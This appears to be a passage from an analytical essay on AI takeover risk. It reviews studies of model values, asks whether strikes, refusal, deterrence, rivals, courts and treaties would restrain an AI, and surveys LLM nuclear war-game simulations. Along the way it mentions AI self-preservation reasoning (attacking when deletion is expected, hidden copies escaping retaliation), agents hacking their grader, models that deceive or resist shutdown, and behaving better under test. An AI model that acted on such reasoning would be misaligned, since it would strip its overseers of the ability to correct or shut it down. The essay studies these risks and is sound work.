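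Davidson recognises this problem but thinks it is smaller than it looks, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for laws and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI that took over might therefore still have fairly good goals, while a human who took over would be more likely than an AI to be vengeful or sadistic. This is an important qualification to the shared-interests objection, because cruelty is also part of human nature, whereas an indifferent AI might kill everyone but would not want anyone to suffer.

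### The values of current AI systems

The AI systems of 2026 learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people then train them to behave in ways other people approve of, so they are far from random examples of possible minds. Several recent studies have compared their values with those of humans.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models on 3,000 real-world dilemmas. The models made almost identical decisions, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair. On average, their decisions also resembled those of 47 human participants, who differed widely from one another.

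*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured how far each model's values were from the human average and compared this with the typical distance between people. The models' distance was 87 per cent greater than that benchmark for closed models, which their developers do not release for others to run, and 43 per cent greater for open models. Where the models came closest to human values, they resembled the most socially approved ones.

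These results may be compatible. A correlation shows whether two sets of answers follow the same pattern, so a model that exaggerated every human preference could still correlate perfectly with the average person. *Deflecting the Value Compass* also cites research showing that models express a narrow range of values, typical of rich, educated Western societies. Training seems to have made models much more like humans than a random mind would be, but their answers are closest to the ones that respectable people approve of.

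A model's stated values may not predict what it does. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to abstract questions with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the concrete cases, the models gave less weight to broad, abstract concerns and more to established practices, personal freedom and the welfare of people close at hand. *Knowing But Not Doing* found a gap between stated values and decisions in both models and people. Neither study put a model in a position to take power.

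In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Early humans had no concept of genes, so evolution could not have made spreading them a goal in the same way. Models that have deceived people or resisted being shut down have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith still thinks their underlying motives may be quite alien.

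Carlsmith also argues that an AI can be safe without having exactly the right ideals. It must reliably refuse to seize power, and it can do that even if its other motives are strange, just as a program can recognise pictures reliably without seeing them as a person does. This gives people another way out of the dilemma, because tiny differences in ideals are most dangerous in an agent that nobody can correct. He adds that relying on such a refusal in machines smarter than people would still be extremely dangerous.

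*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from February 2026, predicts that any human-like decency will disappear as AI improves. It argues that language models imitate people, and since most people aren't ruthless, the models aren't either. To get far beyond what humans know, an AI would have to search for whatever actions produce the desired result. That kind of search tends to teach an AI to avoid getting caught lying rather than to avoid lying. Davidson has a milder worry of the same kind, because developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer grades automatically, which rewards success more than kindness.

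The essay attributes language models' abilities almost entirely to imitation, but AI systems have since proved theorems that no human had proved. Either imitation can take them further than the essay suggests, or training by results already contributes a great deal to their abilities. The OpenAI agents that tried to break into the program grading them behaved much as the essay would predict. Their behavior is evidence of ruthlessness about particular tasks, but so far it doesn't show that they wanted to control the future.

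If such behaviour became more common, the similarity between models would make it more dangerous. The ten models made nearly identical decisions, so switching to another company's system might not help.

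## Would the institutions that restrain people also restrain an AI?

Cruel and selfish people usually do limited harm, because they need help from others who can refuse it, they have rivals, and they can go to prison. If the same restraints worked on an AI, it would matter less whether its values were good. But each restraint depends on something about people that may not be true of an AI.

| Restraint | Why it works on people | Why it might not work on an AI |
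|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Rulers and companies need workers, taxpayers and soldiers | Machines might do the work and the fighting |
| Refusal | Orders pass through people who can say no | Copies of one system might all obey |
| Deterrence | Leaders fear losing their lives, cities and power | Hidden copies might survive any retaliation |
| Rivals | Competitors are about as clever and as fast | One system might outpace all the others |
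| Law | Courts can take away a person's freedom | Courts can punish only the AI's owner |

### Dependence on workers, soldiers and taxpayers

In March 1920 rebel German troops seized Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike and stopped the trains, gas and electricity. Many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. Kapp couldn't govern, and he fled after four days.

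A government's dependence on its citizens restrains it much less if it can get money without their work. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and most of these states rely on oil. In Equatorial Guinea, foreign companies began pumping large amounts of oil in the 1990s, and average income rose to one of the highest in Africa. Teodoro Obiang, who had taken power in a coup in 1979, stayed in office throughout the boom while most of the population remained poor.

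Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could put every country in this position without any system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People control states and companies openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because these institutions need their labour, taxes and military service.
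2. As AI gets better and cheaper, a company or army that replaces people with it gains an advantage over those that don't.
3. Governments then get less of their revenue from wages, and their security forces contain fewer people who could refuse an order.
4. People can still vote and protest, but a strike no longer hurts anybody, so governments have less reason to listen.
5. People may not be able to use one institution to correct another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on politics, governments can change the law in their favour, and AI-made culture can shape what voters want.

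*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios. It describes their political result as an effective state run by AI in which citizens have no way to take part, and points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

History gives the argument some support. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, suggests it was probably no coincidence that liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution. But rulers can need people and still treat them badly. Slave owners needed workers, and so did Stalin, who starved and imprisoned millions of them. Norway, by contrast, found a great deal of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. It had strong institutions before the money arrived, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence on people that helped to create them, at least for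 some decades.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection. It accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had no economic value. But it argues there is no reason why the people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would also lose power, unless their AI systems were misaligned. If so, the danger is one of two familiar ones, either misaligned AI or a few people ruling everyone else.

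Duvenaud's example of monarchy is one possible answer. Absolute kings became figureheads while keeping their titles, and the owners of AI companies might lose power in the same way. However, kings lost power to ministers and parliaments with aims of their own. An AI that only carried out its owner's wishes would have no such aims, so the example seems to require some misalignment. The objection is therefore mostly right about who would lose power, but that is little comfort to the billions of people who don't run a leading state or an AI company.

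As Richards and colleagues pointed out, an AI that tried to rule would also depend on people at first. But many companies are working to end that dependence, because machines that need fewer workers are cheaper.

### Officers who refused

The best-known refusal is Vasili Arkhipov's aboard the submarine B-59 in October 1962. In the usual version, which Ord follows, Arkhipov vetoed the launch of a nuclear torpedo. The main source is Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, who told the story publicly about forty years later. Orlov recalled that the captain, in a rage, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a formal vote, and some fellow submariners have questioned his memory.

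In his own account, given in 1997, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired past it and dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights. Historians can't be sure how close anybody came to firing, or that Arkhipov alone prevented it. But in both accounts, the captain was exhausted and could have mistaken harassment for war, and a few colleagues were close enough to talk to him.

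Stanislav Petrov's part in the false alarm of September 1983 is clearer, but he had less power than people often suppose. He could not launch missiles. His job was to tell his superiors whether the satellite warning was real, and they could have checked it against radar. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched on a warning from a single system. The arms control researcher Pavel Podvig has also doubted that the alarm would have led to war. Still, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders were already very nervous when they would have received a report of incoming missiles. Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even, so reporting a false alarm took some courage.

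One refusal can be enough on a submarine, but a government with a large army can usually replace a general who refuses. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Army, would not lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The army put him on trial and jailed him, and other officers led the troops in, who killed at least hundreds of people. But two years later, members of an elite KGB unit in Moscow were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed.

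AI could weaken this restraint by replacing many different people with copies of one system. Suppose an order has to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

If ten copies of an AI each have a 20 per cent chance of refusing, but always decide alike, the chance that at least one refuses is only 20 per cent.

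In practice, copies of a language model often give different answers to the same question, but this offers limited protection because people can ask repeatedly. If a model refuses 80 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one yes. An officer would remember the earlier requests and might report them, whereas a fresh copy of a model has no record of them unless someone provides one.

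Developers could train an AI to refuse illegal orders more reliably than soldiers do. It would have no career to protect and would not fear a court martial. But whoever controls the training also decides which orders count as illegal, and an AI that had its own reasons for giving an order could avoid using such systems to carry it out.

### What deterrence requires

Nuclear deterrence between two countries works only if each can strike back after the worst attack the other could make. Each must also value something the other can destroy, believe that the other would retaliate, and expect to be safer if it doesn't attack.

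The United States and the Soviet Union met these conditions well enough to avoid a direct war for more than forty years, though nobody can prove that deterrence was the reason. Nuclear deterrence failed to protect the Falkland Islands, a British territory, from Argentina's invasion in 1982. Argentina's rulers didn't believe Britain would use nuclear weapons over islands with about 1,800 inhabitants, and Britain did not use them.

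An AI has no population or territory, but it could still have something to lose. Almost any goal requires computers and electricity, so destroying data centres would set back an AI whether it was trying to cure cancer or make paperclips. Governments can threaten a system that runs in a few known buildings. The threat is much weaker if copies are hidden on thousands of machines around the world, or if the system operates hospitals and power grids, because retaliation would then hurt people more than the AI. Governments also might not know which system had attacked them.

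An AI's alternatives matter as well. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at zero, and has a 20 per cent chance of success. If it values being left to do its work at 30, it has no reason to attack, since

$$100\times0.2=20<30.$$

But if it expects its developers to delete it next week, doing nothing is also worth zero to it, so even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Harsher threats can't help, because failure already leaves it with nothing. To deter such an AI, people would have to offer it something it valued, perhaps a promise to preserve a copy of it or let it finish some of its work.

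### Rivals, courts and treaties

According to Arbital's comparison of companies with superintelligences, a company faces rivals of its own size, alliances larger than itself, governments, public opinion and trading partners, all made up of people who think at about the same speed. It has to keep most of its promises because others can refuse to deal with it again. An AI that could take its partners' resources would not have this reason to keep its promises. Other AI systems might restrain it if they were nearly as capable, belonged to different owners and had no reason to cooperate with it against people.

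The law also puts managers at personal risk, and they can't pass all of that risk on to their company. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a court convicted its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, of fraud, and he spent about twelve years in custody. But when Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to crimes over its painkiller OxyContin, in 2007 and again in 2020, no member of the Sackler family that owned it went to prison.

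A court can't imprison software, but it can make the AI's owner pay for damage. That gives the owner a good reason to be careful beforehand, though it has no effect on a system that has escaped the owner's control. The incentive is also too weak for the worst outcomes. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that in court, even if its system does a hundred times as much damage, and after an extinction no one would be left to bring a case.

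Treaties can restrain governments that no court could punish. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, which has ended nearly all production of the chemicals it was meant to phase out. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and substitutes were available. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Cheating was fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

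The Biological Weapons Convention failed in its early decades because it had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

An agreement on AI would fall somewhere between the two. Large data centres use enough electricity for inspectors to find them, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy and hide. Unlike refrigerants, powerful AI has no harmless substitute that would give companies and armies most of what they want. A treaty could limit which systems governments and companies build, but it could not bind an AI already acting on its own, though it could help governments work together against it.

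### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have tested how AI behaves in the kind of crisis that Arkhipov and Petrov faced. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. The models chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

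That study had no human players, but in *Human vs. Machine* (also 2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared 21 teams of national security experts (107 people in all) with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each team advised the American president in a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first had to set rules for using a new automated weapon, then respond after it killed Chinese sailors by mistake.

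For 13 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 made the choice about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on only 8. In the first round the models were readier to escalate, particularly by letting the new weapon choose its targets or fire by itself. But the experts were hardly peaceful. Among teams that acted aggressively in the first round, about 90 per cent of the human ones did so again in the second, against 98 or 99 per cent of the simulated ones. (The researchers counted even intelligence gathering as aggressive, so these figures sound worse than they are.)

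The more worrying difference was that the simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told the models that they had to debate. Such a team would be unlikely to include a dissenter like Arkhipov. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, had no significant effect on the results.

Those models are now very old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used more recent ones in a longer contest. Three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident,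 and only the affected player knew it was accidental.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Games that it took to full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

(Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen an extreme action each time.)

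Deterrence worked badly in these games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended because both leaders made concessions. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

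Other studies suggest that a game's design strongly affects the result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave two nuclear-armed countries a border dispute and let the models set their own aims. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson can't tell which difference from Payne's games mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and also let the models propose any action instead of choosing from a list.

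Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, producing 380,560 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent. When the models advised North Korea, 31 per cent of their answers were nuclear threats or attacks, compared with 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

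The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts but not others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

The low rate of nuclear use in this test doesn't contradict Payne's high rate, because a single question lacks the pressure that builds over many turns, when a player has made threats and is losing. Neither study shows whether people would have done better, because neither tested people in the same situations.

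Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models are evidence about models but tell us little about human crises. They think the models may escalate because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. If this is right, the models have learned what people say about nuclear war but not the fear that has made leaders more careful in private.

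These percentages don't estimate the chance that an AI would start a real war, because a model that fires a missile in a game may act differently when the missile is real. The simulations are better evidence about what changes a model's behaviour. An assigned goal or a deadline can apparently make a cautious model reckless, and real armies often work under both.

### Whether AI could be easier to govern than people

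These experiments also illustrate the best argument on the other side, which is that researchers can test an AI extensively before anyone relies on it. They can put it through the same crisis thousands of times, change one detail and compare the results, which nobody can do with a president. They can also copy the system, study its internal workings, replay a bad decision and change the training. One correction can then reach every copy, whereas an army has to train each new officer from the beginning.

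There is some evidence that AI models can be corrected, sometimes easily, whereas nobody has found an equally easy way to make a ruler like Stalin less ruthless. According to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory and unpredictable model in the 2024 study of eight invented countries was the only one not trained with human feedback. One model is a small sample, but *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reran the same kind of game with two simple changes that needed no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially.

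However, tests can miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in situations they don't cover. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in Payne's games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it by far the safest of the three models.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose a system makes a disastrous choice 0.3 per cent of the time. The chance that it passes 1,000 independent tests without one is

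$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx5\%.$$

Passing 1,000 tests without a failure is good evidence that a system's failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That rate would be excellent for an adviser whom a government consulted once in a crisis, but a system that made a million such decisions could still fail about 3,000 times. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave better because it recognises a test.

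People can correct an AI system only while they control it. A system that expects developers to change its goals has a reason to resist them, and one that expects to be deleted has little to lose by attacking. Promises that might deter a powerful AI from attacking would also limit developers' freedom to correct it. And because a single change can reach every copy quickly, a thief or disloyal employee could use the same process to corrupt them all.

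The advantages in testing and correction are therefore greatest for systems that people can still switch off and smallest for the kind of AI that the misaligned-agent argument describes. They are a good reason to keep the ability to switch AI off for as long as possible.

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That arrangement would combine a well-tested AI adviser with a person who can refuse. But Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could speed up a crisis, overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. An officer with two minutes to approve an AI's summary might not see the kind of detail that made Petrov suspicious.
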